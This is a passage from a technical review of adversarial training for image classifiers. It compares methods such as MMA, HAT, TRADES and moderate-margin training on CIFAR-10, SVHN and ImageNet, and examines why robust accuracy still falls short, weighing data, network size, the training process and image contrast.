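Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × Σ loss(x),

where the first sum covers correctly classified images and the second covers misclassified ones. Here d(x) is the boundary distance, d_max is the distance beyond which the method stops pushing, and β sets the balance between the two sums. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

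1. It trains on misclassified images without altering them.
2. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD to find a direction of attack, then searches along that direction for the point where the answer changes.
3. If that point is closer than d_max, it trains on the image altered to that point. It also saves the distance as the starting radius for the next pass.
4. It mixes in the loss on unaltered images, because training on boundary points alone made the loss so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

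The method works because a small step that lowers the loss at the nearest boundary point also moves the boundary away from the image. With d_max at 32/255, above the separation ceiling, the network had a clean accuracy of 84.4% and resisted 47.2% of attacks at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. Compared with training at a fixed radius of 8/255, it gained nearly seven percentage points at 16/255 and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. A large d_max does little harm because, when an image's boundary won't move that far, training on that image continues at its current boundary.

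MMA's main weakness is that its search follows a single direction and can overestimate the boundary distance. TRADES also did better than MMA at 8/255, with 52.9% robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy. MMA was ahead only at 16/255 and above, by less than two percentage points. The robust accuracies were all measured against PGD and would probably be lower against AutoAttack.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which keeps a fixed maximum radius but stops each PGD attack a set number of steps after the network first misclassifies the image. Images near the boundary therefore get weaker attacks. In Addepalli and colleagues' comparison at a radius of 16/255, this method had a clean accuracy of 75.3%, ten points higher than Mądry and colleagues' method. Its accuracy against attacks of that size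 was 22.9%, almost four points lower.

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) sort images into groups instead. They first train a network at 8/255 and use DeepFool to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary. The 40% of correctly classified images closest to the boundary get a small radius, the next 30% a medium one and the rest a large one. Misclassified images get no attack. In practice, they replace the distance with the network's highest class score, which takes less compute, and use radii of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255.

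Their loss has two parts. One applies to attacked images and penalises both a low probability for the right class and a high probability for the strongest wrong one. The other applies to clean images and keeps the class scores close to those of a teacher network trained at 6/255. They compared the result with other methods using AutoAttack at 8/255. HAT (helper-based adversarial training) changes labels outside the perturbation ball.

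| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 83.50% | 47.67% | 92.47% | 50.12% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% | 91.25% | 53.44% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% | 92.88% | 51.06% |
| Moderate-margin | 85.32% | 48.49% | 93.45% | 52.13% |

Moderate-margin training improves on Mądry and colleagues' method in every column, but its robust gain on CIFAR-10 is only 0.8 points, and TRADES is more robust on SVHN. Liang and colleagues chose the version of each network with the best robust accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates all the results. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 55.6% against PGD, about seven points higher than against AutoAttack. For TRADES the gap is under five points, so part of the apparent gain under PGD comes from making PGD less effective.

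### Changing labels beyond the usual budget

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training pushes the boundary unnecessarily far away in some attack directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy. HAT is their remedy. It adds a "helper" example at twice the perturbation and labels it with whatever an ordinary network answers on the attacked image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes out the loss for one image as

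CE(f(x), y) + λ × KL(f(x), f(x̂)) + γ × CE(f(x + 2(x̂ − x)), ordinary network's answer on x̂).

CE is cross-entropy, KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, x̂ is the attacked image, and λ and γ are weights. The middle term rewards giving the same answer throughout the ball. Ordinary networks usually get attacked images wrong, so the last term rewards a wrong answer at twice the distance. Together, these two terms push the boundary toward a distance of between one and two training radii from the original image. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, also describes HAT as encouraging consistent answers up to the chosen attack strength but less so beyond it.

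Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code release, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT), reports 84.9% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 79.3% and 33.5% at 12/255. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, HAT's clean accuracy was about 2.5 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' method, and its robust accuracy was 0.4 points lower.

The drawback of HAT is that it deliberately trains the model to make errors. With a radius of 8/255, the helper example is 16/255 from the original image. At that distance, people can still recognise many CIFAR-10 images, and the balls around stored images don't yet meet. HAT is therefore a reasonable choice if no attacker will exceed 8/255, but a poor one if that budget is a guess.

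Addepalli and colleagues go the other way and try to extend robustness to 16/255, allowing for images that have started to look like another class. Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (the "oracle" is a human labeller), starts at a radius of 4/255 and raises it gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255 it trains normally. After that it alternates between two kinds of step:

- It makes an attack at a radius of at least 16/255 and shrinks it to the current radius. The target is a mixture of the network's answers on the clean image and on the larger attack. By the end of training, the clean answer has a weight of 80%.
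- It makes an attack with a penalty on LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features that matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. Such an attack should leave the class recognisable, so the target is the network's answer on the clean image.

On a wide residual network, the new method had a clean accuracy of about 85.3%, as did adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Under AutoAttack, the new method's accuracy was 58.0% at 8/255 and 26.6% at 16/255, compared with 56.2% and 23.1% for AWP.

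Nobody labels the altered images during this training. The network's own prediction is used instead, so if it misclassifies an altered frog as a truck, the mixed target trains it towards "truck". The two special steps mostly protect clean accuracy, but they sacrifice some robustness at the larger budget. When Addepalli and colleagues switched both off in a smaller network but kept the rising radius, clean accuracy dropped from 80.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%.

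Addepalli and colleagues' pictures also suggest that no single radius suits a whole dataset. High-contrast images stayed recognisable under large perturbations, while low-contrast images changed class under smaller ones. SVHN has many low-contrast images, and they judged that changes to SVHN images become visible beyond 4/255. At 12/255, the separation ceiling for SVHN, their network correctly classified 33.6% of test images under AutoAttack.

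### Replacing the balls or removing images

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* drops the perturbation radius and lets the attacker move a training image anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to that image than to any other training image. The cells fill the whole space, so training constrains the decision boundary everywhere.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell justify this with a result on how densely the training images must cover each class. Let h be half the true gap between the classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier resists a budget of ε if every possible image lies within 2(h − ε) of a training image of its class. If a learner is right only on balls of radius h around the training images, the required distance is half that, h − ε. On CIFAR-10, with h set to half the measured separation, these distances are 0.150 and 0.075. The average test image is roughly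 0.475 from its nearest training image, so neither guarantee applies.

"Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints" reports results clearly better than the best of the time on MNIST and competitive on CIFAR-10. But a network that satisfied the constraints perfectly would be a nearest-neighbour classifier, which mislabels about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images under the l∞ distance. The method can therefore do well on photographs only if the network doesn't fully satisfy the constraints, for instance because the attack never reaches the far parts of a Voronoi cell.

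Adversarial pruning, from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019), changes the data instead. It removes as few training images as possible so that any two remaining images from different classes are at least 2r apart, then trains a classifier such as nearest neighbour on the rest. In the earlier toy example with three cats and two dogs, that means removing two images. In the paper's experiments, pruning made nearest-neighbour and tree-based classifiers more robust than adversarial training did.

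*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that, with enough data, nearest neighbour on a pruned set of images approaches the "r-optimal" classifier, which correctly classifies the largest possible share of images under every perturbation of size r. The r-optimal classifier differs from the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose boundary may lie close to many images.

Pruning is a principled way to handle duplicates that carry two labels, as in the raw SVHN data. On CIFAR-10 it removes nothing at any radius below 27/255, so it can't move the boundary. Even where pruning does remove images, it may not help neural networks, since removing images in a similar way raised the robust error of Dai and colleagues' network.

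### Are the margins too small or too large?

These methods are based on opposite views of what goes wrong in training. Ding and colleagues think that training leaves too many images close to the boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) share this concern. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, they say it is unclear whether existing methods increase the margin (the distance to the boundary) of each vulnerable image, and they track how fast the boundary moves relative to individual images. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that the average margin shrinks a great deal during ordinary, non-adversarial training.

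On the other side, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli think that margins grow too large in some directions, as do Liang and colleagues. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) similarly attributes the loss of clean accuracy to training for the same consistency around every image, which complicates the boundary near images that are already close to another class.

The direct measurements support Ding and colleagues. More than a third of their training images ended up almost on the boundary, and Paiton and colleagues found most CIFAR-10 test images much closer to the boundary than to any image of another class. The main evidence for excessive margins is that clean accuracy rises when a method limits them. That result applies to a particular network and training set, and doesn't show that the margins are too large for the data, because the stored images are far enough apart to allow 27/255.

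Both diagnoses can still be right about the same network, since training may push the boundary far from easy images and leave it next to hard ones. It is still doubtful that oversized radii on the hard images are the main cause of lost accuracy, because when Liang and colleagues varied the radius for the group nearest the boundary from 3/255 to 7/255, clean accuracy stayed between 84.8% and 85.3%. Enlarging that group had more effect but showed the familiar trade-off, raising clean accuracy to 87.7% and lowering robust accuracy under PGD from 55.6% to 52.1%.

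More data helps more than any of these adjustments. With extra training images and some other improvements, HAT reached 89.0% clean and 57.7% robust accuracy on a network of similar size, a gain of more than eight points in robust accuracy. By comparison, the methods in Liang and colleagues' table differ by little more than one point on CIFAR-10.

### Choosing a radius for CIFAR-10

For an attack budget of 8/255 in l∞ and a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, a reasonable set of training radii to try is 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16/255. Class separation rules out radii above 27/255, and the upper part of the remaining range is a bad idea because perturbations that large can interfere with human recognition. For the larger radii in the set, the radius should increase gradually during training. Every network should then be tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, whatever its training radius.

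The comparison needs images that were not used in training. Addepalli and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. That is too few to choose between neighbouring radii, because the standard error at a robust accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points. With 5,000 images, it would be 0.7 points.

In the published results, training at 8/255 is clearly better than training at 16/255 against attacks of size 8/255, because the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points without improving robustness to those attacks. The results don't show whether training at 10/255 would be slightly better still.

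If the attacker may go up to 16/255, the choice depends on how many images will come under attack. Let q be that share. With Mądry and colleagues' method and the accuracies that Addepalli and colleagues measured, the overall accuracy is

- (1 − q) × 81.1% + q × 15.8% for a radius of 8/255
- (1 − q) × 64.9% + q × 26.7% for a radius of 16/255.

The larger radius is better only if more than about 60% of images are under attack. Addepalli and colleagues' own method is better than AWP at 8/255 once about 7% of images are under attack, because on the same small network it loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and gains 3.1 points at 16/255.

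When the attack budget is unknown, Bouniot and colleagues suggest averaging accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to a maximum. By this measure, the training method matters more than the radius in Ding and colleagues' results. Averaged up to 16/255, accuracy is about 47% for training with a fixed radius of 8/255, 46% for 16/255, 49% for MMA and 52% for TRADES.

A training radius is probably too small if a slightly larger one clearly raises robust accuracy at 8/255 and hardly lowers clean accuracy. Another sign is that many held-out images have a boundary distance between the training radius and 8/255.

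A training radius is too large for the 8/255 budget if clean accuracy drops and robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't rise. A training loss stuck near 2.30 is a more serious warning, because that is the loss (ln 10) of a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. If increasing the radius gradually makes the loss start falling, the radius was too large for the start of training but may be usable later. A large share of training images with boundary distances near zero means that the attacks are too strong for those images. The radius is also too large if people shown the attacked training images start naming other classes, even if the accuracy figures are good.

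## Explaining why trained networks fall short

On CIFAR-10, the measured distances between classes are large enough to allow a perfect robust score on the images in the dataset at the usual attack budget. Changing the training radius has brought networks only slightly closer to that score. Researchers have proposed several causes, including too little data, networks that are too small, the training process and the geometry of the images. Later experiments help to separate these causes.

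### Accuracy in late 2026

The top-ranked network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard fails on about 26% of test images at an l∞ budget of 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues did slightly better with a Vision Transformer instead of the usual convolutional network (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

On ImageNet, the leaderboard is further behind published results. The best network in Bunzel's tables, which come from RobustBench, has a robust accuracy of 62.12%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% with a billion-parameter network and more than a billion training images, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%.

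| Dataset and l∞ budget | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* | 83.9% | 71.0% |

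Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 network as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. It uses MeanSparse, an added step that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features and so interferes with the gradients an attack relies on. An attack that works around this interference lowers the figure to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the network second. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowers a MeanSparse network from 44.78% to 42.25%. The 62.12% for ImageNet is also a MeanSparse result under AutoAttack, so it may be a point or two too high.

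How much clean accuracy robust networks lose depends on which ordinary networks they are compared with. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ordinary networks in the ImageNet comparison were trained with an older recipe, so a newer one would widen the gap. The strongest robust networks in the table above are 3.7 points behind the best ordinary networks of any design on CIFAR-10 (99.5%) and 7.1 points behind on ImageNet (91.0%).

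Most of the remaining CIFAR-10 failures come from attacks. Wu and colleagues' network misclassifies 4.2% of unaltered images and loses another 20.8 points of accuracy under attack. The billion-parameter ImageNet network loses more accuracy to errors on unaltered images (16.1 points) than to attacks (12.9 points).

### Good scores on training images, poor scores on new ones

In 2020, Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing training images with test images. The table shows their results for Mądry and colleagues' method. The second column gives the smallest distance between classes divided by the distance the budget requires.

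| Dataset | Separation ÷ 2ε | Clean accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 82.3% |
| MNIST (budget 0.1) | 3.7 | 99.5% | 99.95% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 91.7% | 79.9% | 54.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the trained network's decision boundary stays outside the balls around nearly all training images but passes close to about half of the test images. Yang and colleagues concluded that current methods generalise badly. On SVHN, the network also failed on a fifth of its own training images, so generalisation is only part of the problem there. All these figures come from ten-step PGD, and AutoAttack would give lower robust accuracy.

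Part of the CIFAR-10 gap came from the training recipe. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes "robust overfitting", in which robustness on test images gets worse during training although the training loss keeps falling. The paper lists a network of similar size, trained on the same 50,000 photographs, that reaches 55.27% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That is almost 12 points above the 2020 result, which was measured against a weaker attack.

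Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout and reported that it narrowed the gap in accuracy between training and test images. Adding this gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which shows how dropout narrowed the gap.

| Dataset and method | Training, no dropout | Training, dropout | Test, no dropout | Test, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, Mądry and colleagues' method | 79.9% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 57.9% |
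| SVHN, robust self-training | 87.4% | 66.5% | 51.4% | 55.2% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 82.0% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 93.5% | 87.1% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 85.3% | 73.3% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 91.2% | 78.8% | 48.6% | 52.3% |

The gap between training and test results narrows mostly because results on the training images get worse. Test robustness improved for all three methods on SVHN, but only for TRADES on CIFAR-10. With dropout, the SVHN networks fail on about a third of their training images and on only slightly more of the test images.

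A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper thought the discussion of generalisation was weak and asked for a comparison with early stopping, which ends training before robustness on new images declines. The reviewer also objected to the ten-step attack but withdrew the objection after seeing results from a stronger attack.

### Smoothness as an explanation

The other suspected cause in 2020 was a lack of smoothness. The scores of the existence theorem's classifier change slowly around each image, so Yang and colleagues measured how steeply real networks' scores change. For each test image, they searched the ball for the point with the largest change in scores per unit of l∞ distance, and averaged the results over images. On CIFAR-10 the average was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after Mądry and colleagues' method and 13 for the strongest TRADES setting. Smoother networks were usually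 more robust.

Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed to exceptions in the paper's tables. On the smaller MNIST network, the strongest TRADES setting gave by far the smoothest scores, with a steepness of 2.9, but its robust accuracy was 93.7%. Mądry and colleagues' method had a steepness of 8.8 and a robust accuracy of 97.2%. On Restricted ImageNet, a TRADES network was six times as steep as one trained with robust self-training but still slightly more robust. The authors' reply did not persuade the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

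CIFAR-10 has an even clearer exception. Gradient regularisation, which penalises a steep loss at each training image without running an attack, produced a steepness of 28.5 and a robust accuracy of 21.3%. Mądry and colleagues' method produced nearly the same steepness, 26.2, but twice the robust accuracy.

These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which requires a clear lead for the correct class as well as smooth scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten makes them ten times as smooth but doesn't change the network's answers or robustness. Steepness could therefore help explain the failures if researchers compared it with the lead on each image, but the averages alone can't explain them.

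### More examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their Gaussian model, one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of channels.

In one example of that model, each of 3,072 channels averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. Values aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each channel by 0.5. The learner flips the signs of examples from the second class, averages all its examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

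| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | about 2% |
| 4 | above 99.99% | about 75% |
| 16 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise. The errors from these thousands of noisy weights largely cancel out on an unaltered input, but they add up under attack because the attacker can push every channel in the harmful direction. Gaussian classes always overlap slightly, but the best classifier for this problem is still almost perfectly robust, so the low score comes from a lack of data.

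Researchers have since used image generators to increase the amount of training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated images and no outside photographs. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, robust accuracy is 55.27% without generated images, 63.35% with 1 million, 67.31% with 20 million and 70.69% with 50 million. The three networks that used generated images also trained longer than the one that didn't, and the network with 50 million is larger, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

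Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training the same transformer for the same number of passes and changing only the share of generated images. They used a 40-step PGD attack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Adding generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy by 17 points, so there was no trade-off between them at this stage. The size of the gain is probably specific to this setup. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets, and early stopping, which Wu and colleagues didn't use, would have helped the network trained without generated images most.

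The gain also shows that the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs already contained enough information for a robust accuracy above 70%, since the generator learned from the same photographs. Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit applies to every learning method, including one that trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. A shortage of information therefore can't explain why networks trained without generated images stop near 55%. Their adversarial training made poor use of the data it had. A shortage of information may still contribute to the errors that remain with generated images.

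Huang and colleagues found further evidence that the photographs contain unused information. Their method makes the classifier's features for an attacked image similar to those the generator computes for a slightly noisy copy of the original. Without any generated images, it raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. When training also used 20 million generated images, the method raised robust accuracy on a similar network by only 0.6 points, which suggests that matching the generator's features and training on its images supply much of the same information.

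As a control, they replaced the generator's features with those of a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With a million generated images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% achieved without any matching. Learning to generate images therefore seems to matter, since seeing noise in training was not enough.

Generated images help on ImageNet too, though less. In Huang and colleagues' tests, four million of them raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% and its clean accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%.

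Some of the progress on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other photographs. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether robustness scores are inflated because generated training images resemble the benchmark's test images in their features. Some resemblance is expected, since the generator imitates photographs from the same collection. But a classifier for a street camera would not have that advantage unless its generator had learned from pictures like the camera's.

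### Larger networks

A network trained on enough data might still be too small to represent a robust boundary. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that this can happen even when the classes are well separated. A moderately large network can fit the balls around a finite training set, but robustness on new images from the same classes may require a network whose size grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the images vary.

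A network that is too small will fail to be robust on some separated dataset, and a counting argument shows that the number of parameters needed can be enormous. Suppose the possible images fill a region 1 unit wide in k independent directions, and the region divides into patches 0.2 wide. That makes 5^k patches, or about 10 million for k = 10 and 9 × 10²⁰ for k = 30. If each patch can belong to either class, the network needs enough parameters to handle every possible arrangement. Li and colleagues show that the same is true even when a flat boundary separates the classes. A flat boundary gives perfect clean accuracy, but it may pass too close to some images, and a robust boundary has to bend around them.

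The theorem is consistent with the CIFAR-10 pattern of high robust accuracy on training images and low robust accuracy on test images. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on the test set don't refute it, because fitting a finite list of images is the easy part of the theorem. But the result is a worst case. Photographs don't receive their labels patch by patch at random, and a network that captures their regularities may need far fewer parameters.

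Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a more modest requirement. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels more closely than the best possible predictor could, so that it must be memorising some of the noise. Then somewhere its output changes at a rate of at least about

√( n × d / p ),

where d is the number of channels. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about n × d. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that is 154 million. The wide residual network that Yang and colleagues used has about 56 million parameters, and the formula makes it only about 1.7 times as steep as a network with 154 million.

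The law is weak evidence about CIFAR-10 for several reasons. It leaves out constant factors, and it becomes weaker as labels become less noisy, while CIFAR-10's labels are mostly clear. It also bounds the steepest change anywhere, measured in l2, while robustness at 8/255 depends on the scores near each image. The relevant d is probably well below 3,072, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

Experiments suggest that model size matters less than data and training time. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer had about a third as many parameters as the largest standard wide residual network, yet it was slightly more robust, at 71.31% compared with 70.69%. A larger transformer reached 72.17%, while training the smaller one three times as long raised its robustness to 72.52%. Training the larger transformer five times as long gave the best result, 74.97%. Under the scaling law of Bartoldson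 and colleagues, going from 316 million parameters to an unlimited number would add about 5 points, while going from 100 million perfect generated images to an unlimited number would add about 11.

### The training process

Training may miss a robust classifier even if one exists, is small enough and can be learned from the data. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested this with image datasets whose best classifier they could calculate exactly. They fitted mixtures of Gaussian distributions to real photographs, then drew new images and labels from the mixtures. For some of these datasets, they could prove that the classifier with the lowest clean error was also robust.

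Convolutional networks with standard training on those datasets were still easy to attack. Support vector machines with a smooth kernel, an older kind of classifier that favours a wide margin, learned robust boundaries from the same images. The images therefore contained enough information to learn robust boundaries without losing accuracy. The networks' vulnerability must come from their design, the training procedure or both.

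The experiment explains the weakness of ordinary networks better than the limits of adversarial training. An ordinary network's loss doesn't penalize a boundary for being close to the images. Adversarial training does penalize this, at least up to the training radius, yet the strongest adversarially trained networks still fail on a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images. Support vector machines can't simply replace networks, because they are much less accurate on photographs.

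Theory is more encouraging about how adversarial training performs on the training images. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues proved in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that it brings a sufficiently wide two-layer network to a low robust loss on separated training images. The required width and training time are polynomial, whereas an earlier proof needed both to be exponential. But the required width grows very quickly as the gap between the balls shrinks, and the theorem does not cover new images.

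Finding a robust classifier can also be computationally hard. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Sébastien Bubeck and others in which finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. The example is artificial and doesn't show that classifying photographs poses the same difficulty. Training on the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 fit them almost perfectly, so the computation is manageable for a known set of images.

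### Contrast and the distance between classes

Comparing datasets gives little support for the idea that the distances between classes explain which datasets are hard. CIFAR-10's ratio of class separation to attack budget is more than twice SVHN's, but with Mądry and colleagues' method, its robust accuracy on test images is lower. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same ratio, but their robust accuracies are 98.0% and 43.5%. Datasets also differ in how hard they are to classify without an attack, so a better test changes the distances and keeps the task the same.

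In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered all the training and test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that left the content recognisable, such as blurring the images or increasing their contrast. Networks with ordinary training had similar clean accuracy on the different versions, but adversarially trained networks had very different robust accuracies, even though the budget and the task were the same. The paper offers only initial attempts at an explanation.

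Both alterations change the distance between classes. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so it can't increase the l∞ distance between two images. The contrast adjustment pushes pixel values away from mid-grey. At one setting, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.28 and 0.72, which more than doubles their difference. Two bright values such as 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.89 and 0.97, so their difference shrinks. The largest difference between two images usually involves a dark pixel and a bright one, so the l∞ distance will often grow.

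In the extreme case, every pixel value becomes 0 or 1, and any two different images are 1.0 apart. A classifier can undo every change smaller than 0.5 by rounding, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Distance fully explains robustness here, because small changes cannot alter any information in the images.

In ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the closest stored images of different classes are already more than three times as far apart as a budget of 8/255 requires. So if higher contrast makes a network more robust at that budget, the reason can't be that it removes conflicts between stored images. A more likely reason is that higher contrast enlarges the features that distinguish the classes, while the attacker's budget stays the same. The minimum distance between classes doesn't measure the size of these features, since it depends on one channel of one pair of images.

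### Why training fits at 8/255 and fails at larger l2 budgets

Adversarial training fits about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images at an l∞ budget of 8/255. But the wide residual network that Dai and colleagues trained at an l2 budget of 3 had a robust error of 57% on its own training images, even though the unavoidable error is near zero according to the optimal-loss calculations. The l2 task is much harder because the network must resist every attack allowed at 8/255 and many others. An l∞ change of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.74, so an l2 ball of radius 3 contains the entire l∞ ball. It also contains much larger changes to individual pixels, such as turning three black pixels white or changing 36 channels by 0.5 each.

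The budgets also differ in how much room they leave for a boundary between classes. In l∞, 8/255 is 30% of half the smallest distance between classes. In l2, half the smallest distance is 1.41, and a budget of 3 is more than twice that, so the balls around the closest pairs of images from different classes overlap. Few pairs are this close, so the unavoidable error stays low, but a boundary has much less space to pass between the remaining balls.

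A lack of parameters is an unlikely cause of this failure. Dai and colleagues used only 3,000 images, and larger networks generally didn't help at higher budgets. The training procedure is a more likely cause. In Ding, Sharma and colleagues' tests at an l∞ radius of 24/255, training collapsed when the radius was fixed but not when it rose gradually. The images and final radius were the same in both cases, so the collapse came from keeping the radius fixed throughout training.

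The main obstacle therefore changes with the budget. At 8/255, training can fit the training images, and the larger problem is the network's performance on new images. At much larger budgets, training doesn't fit even the training images. SVHN seems to lie in between, because networks trained on it already fail on many training images at 8/255.

Most of the explanations are compatible. Limited data, limited size and a poor training process can all leave the boundary too close to new images, and fixing one may reveal that another is also a limit. The theorems of Li et al. and Schmidt et al. both predict good results on training images and bad ones on test images, but they imply different remedies, and on CIFAR-10 extra images have helped much more than extra parameters. The view that accuracy and robustness must conflict at 8/255 is much harder to reconcile with the evidence, since generated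 images raised both together.

None of this identifies what limits the strongest current networks. RobustBench notes that its leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images, far too many to train on repeatedly, as earlier networks did with 50,000 photographs. The network's robust accuracy on those generated images would help settle the question. A figure near 95% would mean that generalisation is still the main problem. A figure closer to 75% would mean that the network is failing to fit its training data, and that more images of the same kind would help little.
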